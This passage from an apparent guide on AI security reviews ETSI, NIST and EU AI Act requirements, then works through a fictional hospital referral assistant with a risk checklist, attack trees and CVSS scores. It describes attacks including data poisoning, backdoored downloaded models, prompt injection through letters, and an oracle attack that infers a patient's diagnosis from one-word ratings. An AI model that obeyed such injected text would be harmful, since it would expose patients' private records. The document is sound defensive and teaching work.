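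The UK published its code in January 2025. ETSI issued a first version in April, which already had 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted the full European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. The deadline did not oblige any company to follow the standard.

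The overlays are behind schedule. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. But the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only that outline and a 2025 concept paper when NIST updated it on 20 October.

The outline is already of some use. One of its two examples is a model that screens job applicants, which resembles a loan model because outsiders supply the inputs and have a reason to lie. The outline is written for organisations that already have the standard SP 800-53 safeguards for systems of moderate importance. A small lender without those safeguards would have to put them in place first, since the overlays will cover only what AI adds.

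### Poisoned data in three documents

Suppose a clerk at the bank has been relabelling defaulters as good payers. An engineer who looks this up in NIST AI 100-2 first has to decide whether it is an availability attack (its term for general damage), targeted poisoning or a backdoor, because the countermeasures differ. According to the security company Venafi, an earlier edition recommended countering availability attacks by cleaning the data, grouping similar records, and keeping evidence of where data came from and whether anyone had changed it. Such cleaning may miss a backdoor.

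ATLAS treats poisoning as one step in a longer attack. An attacker may first have to find out what data the target uses and get access to it, and after poisoning it he has to exploit the result. This view helps a red team plan a test, and it helps an investigator who has found the swapped labels and wants to know how the clerk was able to change them. One of the ATLAS case studies is Tay, Microsoft's chatbot.

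ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers, operators and whoever controls the data to check and clean it, and to repeat this when they revise the model after user feedback or continued learning. If developers use public data, they have to document where it came from and how they obtained it. They should also record the address of each page and the time they downloaded it. ETSI recommends this because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". A developer who hears about a poisoned website can use these records to check whether its pages are in the training data.

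But the standard leaves the choice of checks to the developer. Most of Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty code passed a public set of filters, so a developer could run those filters, meet the requirement and still train on the faulty code. ETSI also requires the bank to protect training data against unauthorised access, but that wouldn't stop the clerk, who was authorised to change the records. The standard's requirements for version control and an audit trail are more likely to expose him.

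### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates many systems according to their use. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The bank's loan model is therefore high-risk if it is used on people in the EU, but its card-fraud detector is not. A complaints assistant that only drafts replies is probably not high-risk either.

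Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They have to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- poisoning of the training data
- tampering with pre-trained components
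- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The third item probably covers prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs, as in the story about Google Translate. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no particular test, so much depends on what regulators and courts accept as "appropriate".

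Most of these duties fall on the "provider", which develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan model is a provider. One that buys a model is normally a "deployer" with lighter duties, but it can become a provider by changing the system substantially.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable foundation models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This protection covers theft of the weights, which matters less for the bank's two-weight model than for a model that cost millions to train. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes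 security measures in more detail.

In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk duties through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It came into force on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
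| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must also comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, for listed uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts |

Article 55 may therefore already apply to a large foundation model that the bank rents, while the bank has until December 2027 to meet Article 15. Fines for breaching either article can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher.

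Following EN 304 223 will not automatically satisfy Article 15. A company gets a legal presumption of compliance if it follows a "harmonised" standard that the EU has officially recognised for the Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. ETSI has also checked its own work for gaps against the Act's requirements, according to workshop slides by Cadzow. The bank could still use its ETSI paperwork as evidence, but it would have to argue that the measures were appropriate.

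### Too many frameworks

In April 2026, people from NIST, OWASP, the Berryville Institute and several other organisations met near Washington to discuss how to secure AI. In *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, the reporter Goldman (2026) wrote that the field "remains fragmented", with overlapping frameworks and little agreement on where to start. The documents support that description. OWASP's list for language models puts prompt injection first, while Berryville's starts with recursive pollution. Both choices make sense because OWASP writes for people who build applications and the Berryville researchers are more concerned with how models are made, but a bank that reads both lists still has to choose where to start.

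Rob van der Veer, who led the meeting and founded the AI Exchange, wants the organisations to align their guidance. Much of this work is cross-referencing. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces EN 304 223 to the UK code and to earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* combines ATLAS with NIST's standards, and the overlays will link safeguards to the numbered attacks in NIST AI 100-2. In the consultation on the Cyber AI Profile, industry strongly preferred adding AI to existing security structures over building separate ones, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

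Cross-references help only if they are current and specific. ETSI's principle on threats and risks refers to ten other documents. One is the 2023 edition of NIST's attack catalogue, although the newer edition with the index had been out for nine months. In the draft Profile, the first eight outcomes range from understanding the organisation's mission to setting its tolerance for risk. Their references for securing AI systems are all to the same two OWASP entries, one of them about supply chains. A bank that followed these references would learn little about its mission.

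The overlap also lets one piece of work serve several documents. If the bank records where each dataset came from and who changed it, it meets part of the ETSI standard and prepares for the provenance safeguard that NIST proposes for its overlays. The same record would help the bank show a regulator what it has done about poisoning under Article 15.

### What compliance shows

EN 304 223 has 72 numbered provisions. In 49 of them, the word "shall" marks a requirement. The other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. Some important steps are only recommended. Operators have to keep logs, but analysing them is a recommendation, so the bank could meet every requirement without anyone reading its logs. Operators also have to write and test a recovery plan, but the standard only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state.

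Other provisions are hard to apply literally. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that a system can "withstand" adversarial attacks, yet warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they use. Researchers have broken so many defences that an assessor can't demand a system that withstands every attack, and has to decide how much resistance is enough. The standard also limits a system's permissions to those it needs to function. If the bank decides that its complaints assistant needs to pay refunds, assesses the risk and accepts it, the assistant can comply with the standard and still pay an attacker. ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformance, which may make such decisions more consistent.

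Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues (2025) identified 136 concerns in three older documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British data protection toolkit and an EU self-assessment list. They reported that the NIST framework failed to address 69% of the risks they found in it, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the British toolkit remained unresolved.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers divided up the concerns. If a framework covers four of ten concerns, 60% are missing. If another researcher splits one of the missing concerns, such as poisoning, into three, the same framework covers four of twelve and 67% are missing. A gap in a general framework may also be deliberate, since NIST's framework refers readers to other documents for security. Studies of texts, like counts of security practices, don't measure breaches.

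A more useful study would have the same red team spend equal time attacking systems that comply with a standard and similar systems that don't. Until the bank has such evidence, it should treat a vendor's claim of compliance as a reason to ask more questions. If the vendor follows EN 304 223, the bank can ask who assessed it, which of the 23 recommendations the vendor skipped, and what it accepted as proof that the model could withstand an attack.

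## How are the questions applied to one system?

A team can also apply the bank's questions about a vendor's compliance to its own design, as long as it decides in advance what would count as an answer. The claim "We restrict access to the training data" needs evidence, such as a list of the accounts that can change the data today, with one recent change traced to the person who made it.

### A checklist from purpose to retirement

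| Stage | Question | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Does the task need machine learning at all? | Results of the simplest alternative, such as a form or a fixed rule, on the same cases |
| | 2. Whom does each kind of mistake harm, and how badly? | An estimate agreed with the people who do the work now |
| | 3. Who would gain from misleading the system? | A list of attackers, with what each wants and can reach |
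| Data | 4. Where did the data come from, and may the team use it? | A dated record for each source, with the permission |
| | 5. Who can change the data or the labels? | Today's list of accounts, and one change traced to a person |
| | 6. Does the data resemble what the system will receive? | A comparison by source, period and group of people |
| | 7. What private details does the model not need? | A search for names, numbers and repeated text after cleaning |
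| Imported parts | 8. What did the team import, and in which versions? | A bill of materials that matches the running system |
| | 9. Can any imported file run code? | The file formats, and a log from loading them in isolation |
| | 10. Who looked for hidden behaviour, and how? | The method, and the triggers it would miss |
| Training | 11. Can the team rebuild the model? | A second training run with similar results |
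| | 12. Do inputs or outputs return as training data? | A diagram of the data flow, checked against the live settings |
| | 13. What has the model memorised? | Attempts to extract made-up records planted in the training data |
| Evaluation | 14. Which mistakes does the average hide? | Error rates for each kind of mistake and each source |
| | 15. How does the system do against someone who adapts? | Tries, hours, what the testers knew, and every success |
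| | 16. Has anyone tested the whole system? | One test case followed from arrival to final action |
| Deployment | 17. What can untrusted text reach? | Every path from outside text to a tool or a private record |
| | 18. What may the model do without approval? | Permissions copied from the live system |
| | 19. What leaves the system, and who receives it? | A list that includes logs and error messages |
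| | 20. How will people work when the model is down? | Notes from a day's rehearsal without it |
| Monitoring | 21. What would reveal a failure? | An alarm that went off in a drill, and the name of whoever answered |
| | 22. Can the team explain an old decision? | One decision reproduced from its input, model version and settings |
| | 23. Can the team go back to an earlier version? | A timed restoration |
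| Retirement | 24. What happens to the weights, logs and copies? | Deletion records that cover backups and suppliers |
| | 25. Who loses access, and what still relies on the outputs? | Cancelled credentials, and a list of dependent systems |

"Nobody knows" is an acceptable answer and often a useful one, because the team can then assign someone to find out. The team should answer the three questions about purpose before it collects any data, since the answers may lead it to cancel the project or reduce its scope.

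### A hospital that sorts referral letters

A fictional hospital receives 100 referral letters a day from outside clinics, or about 25,000 a year. A nurse reads each letter, rates it urgent or routine, and books an appointment. The hospital wants an AI assistant to do this work, so it downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on 200,000 letters from eight earlier years, each with the nurse's rating. The assistant will read each new letter, retrieve the patient's notes, suggest a rating and book an appointment.

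To find out whether the task needs machine learning, the hospital uses last year's letters, which it kept out of the training data. Specialists who know how the cases turned out judge that 1,000 of these letters were urgent. A simple rule that looks for phrases such as "suspected cancer" misses 200 of them, the fine-tuned model misses 50, and the nurses missed 30. A model is therefore worth considering as a second reader, but it would be a poor replacement for the nurses. Booking doesn't need a model, because ordinary software can find the next free urgent or routine appointment.

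The hospital's first design, made before anyone asked these questions, gave the model both jobs. In this sketch of the design's data flow, a double bar marks a trust boundary.

- clinic ‖ inbox ‖ model ‖ calendar
- patients' notes ‖ model
- model ‖ confirmation email ‖ clinic
- public model site ‖ hospital server → fine-tuning → model
- archive of old letters ‖ fine-tuning
- model ‖ logs

In this design, the model finds a patient number in the letter and requests the notes under that number, so whoever writes the letter chooses whose notes the model reads. The model also writes the confirmation email and sends it to the return address in the letter. The same model therefore reads private data, processes text from a stranger, and can send information outside the system.

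The logs are easy to overlook, but they would contain copies of patients' notes, which the technicians who read logs may have no right to see. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws eight trust boundaries around a similar hospital assistant, including one for logs. It assumes that data moving within a boundary is safe because the parts there trust each other. This keeps the analysis short but leaves out employees who misuse their access, so the question about who can change the data still needs an answer.

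The hospital can name several plausible attackers:

- A clinic wants its patients seen sooner. It already writes letters and knows what the hospital counts as urgent, so it can simply exaggerate.
- A thief has taken over a clinic's email account and wants records to sell.
- A receptionist at a clinic wants to know whether his ex-wife is pregnant. He can send a letter about her and see the reply.
- Somebody has tampered with the downloaded model.

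It should also expect accidents. A clinic may mistype a patient number, and the model will read the wrong patient's notes. If one clinic has sent almost only routine cases, the model may learn to associate its letterhead with "routine". The training letters also contain the nurses' mistakes, which at 30 a year would total 240 urgent letters marked "routine". McGraw and colleagues suggest asking what happens if an input drifts, changes or disappears. Here, a group of clinics might adopt a new letter template that leaves out the patient's age.

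### Six risks and their scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They judge likelihood by how much technical skill and knowledge of the hospital's procedures an attacker needs, and they score the easiest route to each harm. Their likelihood scale doesn't suit accidents, which need no attacker, and their impact scale covers only clinical harm, so a stolen archive would score very low. The hospital therefore adds a column for accidents and some wording about records.

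| Score | Likelihood of an attack | Frequency of an accident | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an insider or rare conditions | Less than once in ten years | No clinical harm |
| 2 | Needs effort, stealth or a partly misconfigured system | Once in ten years to once a year | Minor harm to a few patients, easily put right |
| 3 | Feasible with moderate effort | 1 to 10 times a year | Recoverable harm to one patient, or one patient's records exposed |
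| 4 | Uses known techniques, against moderate safeguards | 10 to 100 times a year | Serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many, or hundreds of records exposed |
| 5 | Trivial, or already seen in practice | More than 100 times a year | Life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system, or most records exposed |

The scores below are illustrative. Another team might reasonably move any of them by a point.

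| Risk | Before | Main controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent patient waits for weeks because the model rated the letter routine | 4 × 5 = 20 | A nurse also rates every letter | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| A hostile letter gets other patients' notes out of the hospital | 4 × 4 = 16 | Fixed lookup, one-word answers, standard confirmations | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A letter wins appointments that other patients need more | 4 × 3 = 12 | One booking per referral | 4 × 2 = 8 |
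| The model repeats private text from its training letters | 3 × 4 = 12 | Cleaned training data, one-word answers | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| The downloaded model has a backdoor | 2 × 5 = 10 | The nurse's rating, no tools for the model | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The assistant is down for a day | 3 × 3 = 9 | Nurses who can work without it | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Controls can lower either number, the likelihood or the harm. Scanning the downloaded model would do little to lower the likelihood of a well-hidden backdoor, so the hospital limits what a backdoored model could do. The hospital can't prevent every breakdown, but a breakdown does little harm as long as nurses still read the letters.

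### Missed emergencies

The highest-scoring risk is that the model misses urgent letters, which can happen without an attacker. It misses 50 a year, and those patients could wait weeks for an appointment they need within days.

The hospital decides that a nurse will read every letter on the day it arrives and record her own rating before she sees the model's. If either rating is urgent, the software books an urgent appointment. Suppose she catches 42 of the 50 urgent letters the model misses. The remaining 8 may look routine to anybody, so a second reader doesn't help with them.

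The chief nurse owns this risk. She controls the rota, so she will know if the reading stops, whereas the engineers might not.

For the test, the assistant runs for three months without influencing any bookings, during which about 250 urgent letters should arrive. Nurses working alone would miss seven or eight of them, and nurses with the assistant should miss about two. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of two or fewer misses would be only about 2%. Specialists have to judge which letters were urgent without seeing either rating, and for some patients they can't do so until the diagnosis is clear.

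The medical director accepts the residual risk of about 8 missed letters a year, because the hospital misses about 30 today. Her acceptance lapses if the hospital discovers more than five missed letters in any quarter, and the assistant then stops until the team knows why. Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals, advises makers of medical devices to write down who may accept a risk and at which scores the decision goes to somebody more senior. This is good advice for the hospital too, because a project leader with a launch date to meet has a reason to find every risk acceptable.

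The control uses up most of the time the hospital hoped to save. At three minutes a letter, a nurse needs five hours a day to read all 100, but only half an hour to read the ten or so that the model rates urgent. If she also read a random tenth of the rest, she would see only about 5 of the 50 urgent letters that the model misses each year, and would catch about 4 of those. About 46 urgent patients a year would still wait, compared with 30 now. Sampling takes little time and helps measure the model's mistakes, but it prevents few of them. With the full control, the assistant makes the hospital safer but saves almost no labour, and the hospital may reasonably decide that it isn't worth using.

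### Leaked notes

To address the second risk, the hospital removes the model's access to tools. Ordinary software matches the patient's number, name and date of birth against the hospital's register and fetches only that patient's notes. The model returns one word, "urgent" or "routine", and the software rejects any other output. The software then books the appointment and sends a standard confirmation to the addresses on file.

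The hospital also considers giving the model no notes, which would be a stricter control. Brauchler describes the ideal arrangement as a model that takes in a user's text and returns a response, isolated from everything else, but concedes that this is "limited in utility". When the hospital tests the idea on last year's letters, the model misses 90 urgent letters instead of 50 because it lacks context, such as the fact that a patient with a mild fever had a transplant last month. To avoid missing more emergencies, the hospital keeps the notes and instead blocks the routes through which data could leak.

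Even a one-word output can leak private information. Brauchler describes "oracle attacks", which extract secrets through a series of yes-or-no answers. In his example, a model may only call a joke "funny" or "unfunny", but an attacker can still use those answers to extract its hidden instructions one letter at a time. The receptionist could send a referral about his ex-wife's sore knee and add a sentence telling the model to answer "urgent" if her notes mention a pregnancy. He could then infer the answer from the appointment date. With ten such referrals, each giving one yes-or-no answer, he could in principle pick out one diagnosis from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

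Two further controls make this harder. The software refuses a second referral for the same patient and department while the first is open, so he gets one answer instead of ten. The nurse sees the letter as the same plain text the model receives, which exposes any words hidden in white type on a white background.

The head of medical records owns the risk. Outside specialists get two weeks and a full description of the design to test a copy of the system that holds only invented patients. The design fails if any text from the invented notes gets out. The specialists also report how often they can infer a fact about a patient from the one-word answer. The medical director accepts that a determined insider at a clinic might learn one fact about one patient, and that the hospital might never find out.

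### Attack trees and a standard score

An attack tree starts from something an attacker wants and works back through the steps that would achieve it. An attack-defence tree also marks where each safeguard would interrupt the attacker. For the receptionist's goal, the main steps are to get a letter into the inbox and then make the model obey it. Both are necessary, but there may be several ways to do each.

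Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, combine such trees with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Their invented hospital assistant answers questions from patients and doctors, using patients' records and outside services. For each step they look for a similar published flaw and use its ratings for four things: how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges he needs, and whether a user has to do something. An attack over the internet that is simple and needs neither privileges nor a user's help gets

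exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

When an attacker can choose between alternatives, the tree uses the highest exploitability, because he will pick the easiest. When he needs several steps, it uses the lowest, because the hardest step limits him. At the top of the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi add 3.60 for impact and round up, so this attack scores 7.5.

They then recalculate the prompt injection score with different safeguards in place. They rate the cost of each safeguard from 1 (a small change of settings) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

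| Safeguards | Exploitability | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' devices and sessions | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways of getting at the prompt, such as stolen passwords and keys | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and mark the text that the model reads | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways, and have a person approve important actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

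Adding human approval leaves the score at 5.3, because the protected entry points are already as hard to get past as the approval step. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage of the method because it helps a team avoid adding a second control for the same reduction, though they still see a use for approval as a last resort.

The result doesn't apply to the hospital that sorts letters. Attackers there can reach the prompt without stealing a password, because the hospital invites outsiders to write to it. The first step stays at 3.89 however much the hospital spends on passwords, so only changes to the second step can lower the score. By the same formula, approval alone lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5, and approval with cleaned-up text lowers it to 5.3. A tree makes this difference between the two designs easy to find.

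The figure for cleaned-up text is probably too optimistic. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that measures such as marking untrusted text turn a simple attack into a complex one, but adaptive attackers got past marked text almost every time in the 2025 tests.

Their calculation also leaves out the hospital's best protection against leaks, one-word answers, because it holds impact fixed and compares only how hard the attack becomes. One-word answers don't make the model harder to fool, but they reduce what an attacker gains from fooling it. If the hospital lowers the confidentiality rating from "high" to "low", the CVSS score drops from 7.5 to 5.3 with no change in exploitability. As Nagaraja and Bahsi point out, logging and alarms don't change the exploitability score either. A team that chose safeguards by this score alone would therefore never choose logging.

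In their tables, 13 of the 15 attack paths score 7.5. They explain that most of the paths start from the internet and need no privileges. The scores also match because they rate a manipulated diagnosis, a leak and an outage as equally severe, each with "high" damage to one security goal. They warn that equal scores don't make the risks equivalent, and their simpler 1-to-5 scheme separates harms better. It gives a missed critical illness 4 × 5 = 20 and a mix-up between two patients' conversations 3 × 3 = 9.

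An attack tree begins with an attacker, so it leaves out mistakes that happen without one. A hospital that used only attack trees would never have considered the 50 urgent letters that the model misses when no one is attacking it. The simple scores are good enough to decide which risks to discuss first, and a tree is worth drawing for the attacks near the top of the list.

### Do multiplied scores mean anything?

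Critics of such scores object that a scale from 1 to 5 only gives an order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, suggests replacing the numbers with the letters A to E and asking what B times C would mean. He was criticising a draft security standard for industrial control systems, which multiplied the scores and then divided by 4 to decide how much protection a system needed.

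Multiplication can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step on either scale means a tenfold increase. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 is then ten times as large as one with likelihood 2 and impact 3, yet the first scores 5 and the second scores 6. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from a US military standard, which uses a table instead of multiplying. A one-ounce fuel leak that happens five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, but it gets a lower rating than a 10-pound leak that happens once a week.

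The hospital's scores are a poor measure of how much the risk changes. The nurse reduces missed emergencies from 50 a year to 8, a fall of 84%, but the score falls by only a quarter, from 20 to 15. The score would have changed by the same amount if missed emergencies had fallen from 11 to 9, and not at all if they had fallen from 90 to 11. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the matrices can do worse than chance.

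People also avoid the ends of a scale. According to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard found that about 75% of answers on five-point scales are 3 or 4. In the hospital's table, nine of the twelve likelihood and impact scores before controls are 3 or 4, also 75%.

Krisper would give up the matrix and estimate real quantities as ranges, such as "between 3 and 20 missed letters a year". That is clearly better for accidents, which the hospital can count, but much harder to do for attacks. According to Censinet, the February 2026 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling. Censinet recommends scoring exploitability and clinical impact instead. FDA (2026) notes that its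 guidance generally creates no legal duties, and the hospital's assistant may not count as a device, but the argument still applies because a few past attacks are weak evidence of what the next attacker will try.

The two positions are compatible if the hospital treats accidents and attacks differently. According to JD Supra, an earlier FDA draft recommended something close to this, with one assessment for the probability of harm and a separate one for exploitability. The hospital can state missed emergencies as a number per year with a range. For the leak, it can describe what the attacker needs and would get, without multiplying likelihood by impact. Braband likewise keeps the grid of likelihood and impact but does not multiply them.

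Cox reaches a milder conclusion than Krisper and would allow matrices if their users are cautious and explain the judgements behind each rating. The explanation is probably worth more than the score, because a colleague can dispute "likelihood 4, because the technique is public and any clinic can send a letter" but not a bare "16".

### When a checklist becomes a ritual

A team that fills in the same form every year soon learns which answers cause no trouble. One person copies last year's text and another signs it, but nobody looks at the system. Part of Braband's complaint about the draft standard was similar. He called the standard dangerous because people who calculate a score no longer have to think about security in words.

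The answers to the 25 questions could go out of date without anyone noticing. Asking for evidence helps, because its age is easier to see. A list of accounts printed two years ago is obviously old, while the statement "access is restricted" doesn't show when it was last checked. It also helps to have someone from outside the team pick a question each quarter and watch the team answer it from scratch, which makes that answer hard to fake. For example, the outsider could time the team as it restores last month's model.

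A hospital can also check whether the reviews lead to changes. In the example, the model lost the ability to make bookings because of the first question, and lost access to other patients' notes because of the question about untrusted text. If a year of reviews produces no change to a design, a test or a permission, it is more likely that the reviews have stopped working than that the system is unusually good.

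A fixed list of questions will still miss risks that nobody thought of when writing it. McGraw and colleagues write that every machine learning design deserves its own risk analysis. The hospital found the risks involving letterheads and ex-wives, which none of the 25 questions mentions, by thinking about its own clinics.

### Changes that should reopen the analysis

A risk is accepted for one design at one time. Nagaraja and Bahsi note in their scoring paper that if a team hardens the most likely attack route, a less likely one, such as poisoning the model, may become the main threat, and the score should change accordingly. The hospital can list in advance the changes that would make an accepted risk no longer accepted.

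| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| A new source of data, or a new letter template | Where the data comes from, who can alter it, and error rates for that source |
| A new model version, fine-tuning run or set of instructions | All the old tests, the hostile letters and the search for memorised text |
| A new tool or permission | Everything that outside text can now reach |
| A new supplier, or new terms from an old one | Who receives patients' data, and what the supplier can change |
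| New senders, or many more letters | The list of attackers, and whether nurses still have time to read |
| New medical rules about what is urgent | The ratings in the training data |
| A published attack on a defence that the hospital uses | Every score that relied on the defence |
| An incident or a near miss, here or at a similar hospital | The assumption that failed |
| A year without any of these | The whole checklist |

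Most changes to a system require repeating only part of the analysis. If the hospital adds an online service that translates letters from abroad, the training data stays the same, so the answers about it still hold. But patients' details now leave the hospital, and third-party software translates the text before the model reads it. Nagaraja and Bahsi list a tampered translator among the routes for prompt injection. The nurse, who reads the translation, could not tell that it differed from the original.

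Engineers may not hear about a new rota, though they will hear about a new model version. Suppose that a year later the hospital saves money by letting the nurse skip every letter that the model rates routine, with no change to the software. The score for missed emergencies goes back up from 15 to 20, and the backdoor score from 6 to 10, because her reading was the main control for both. The outage score will also rise towards 9 as the nurses lose practice at sorting letters themselves. The chief nurse should therefore have to reopen the analysis before she changes the rota.
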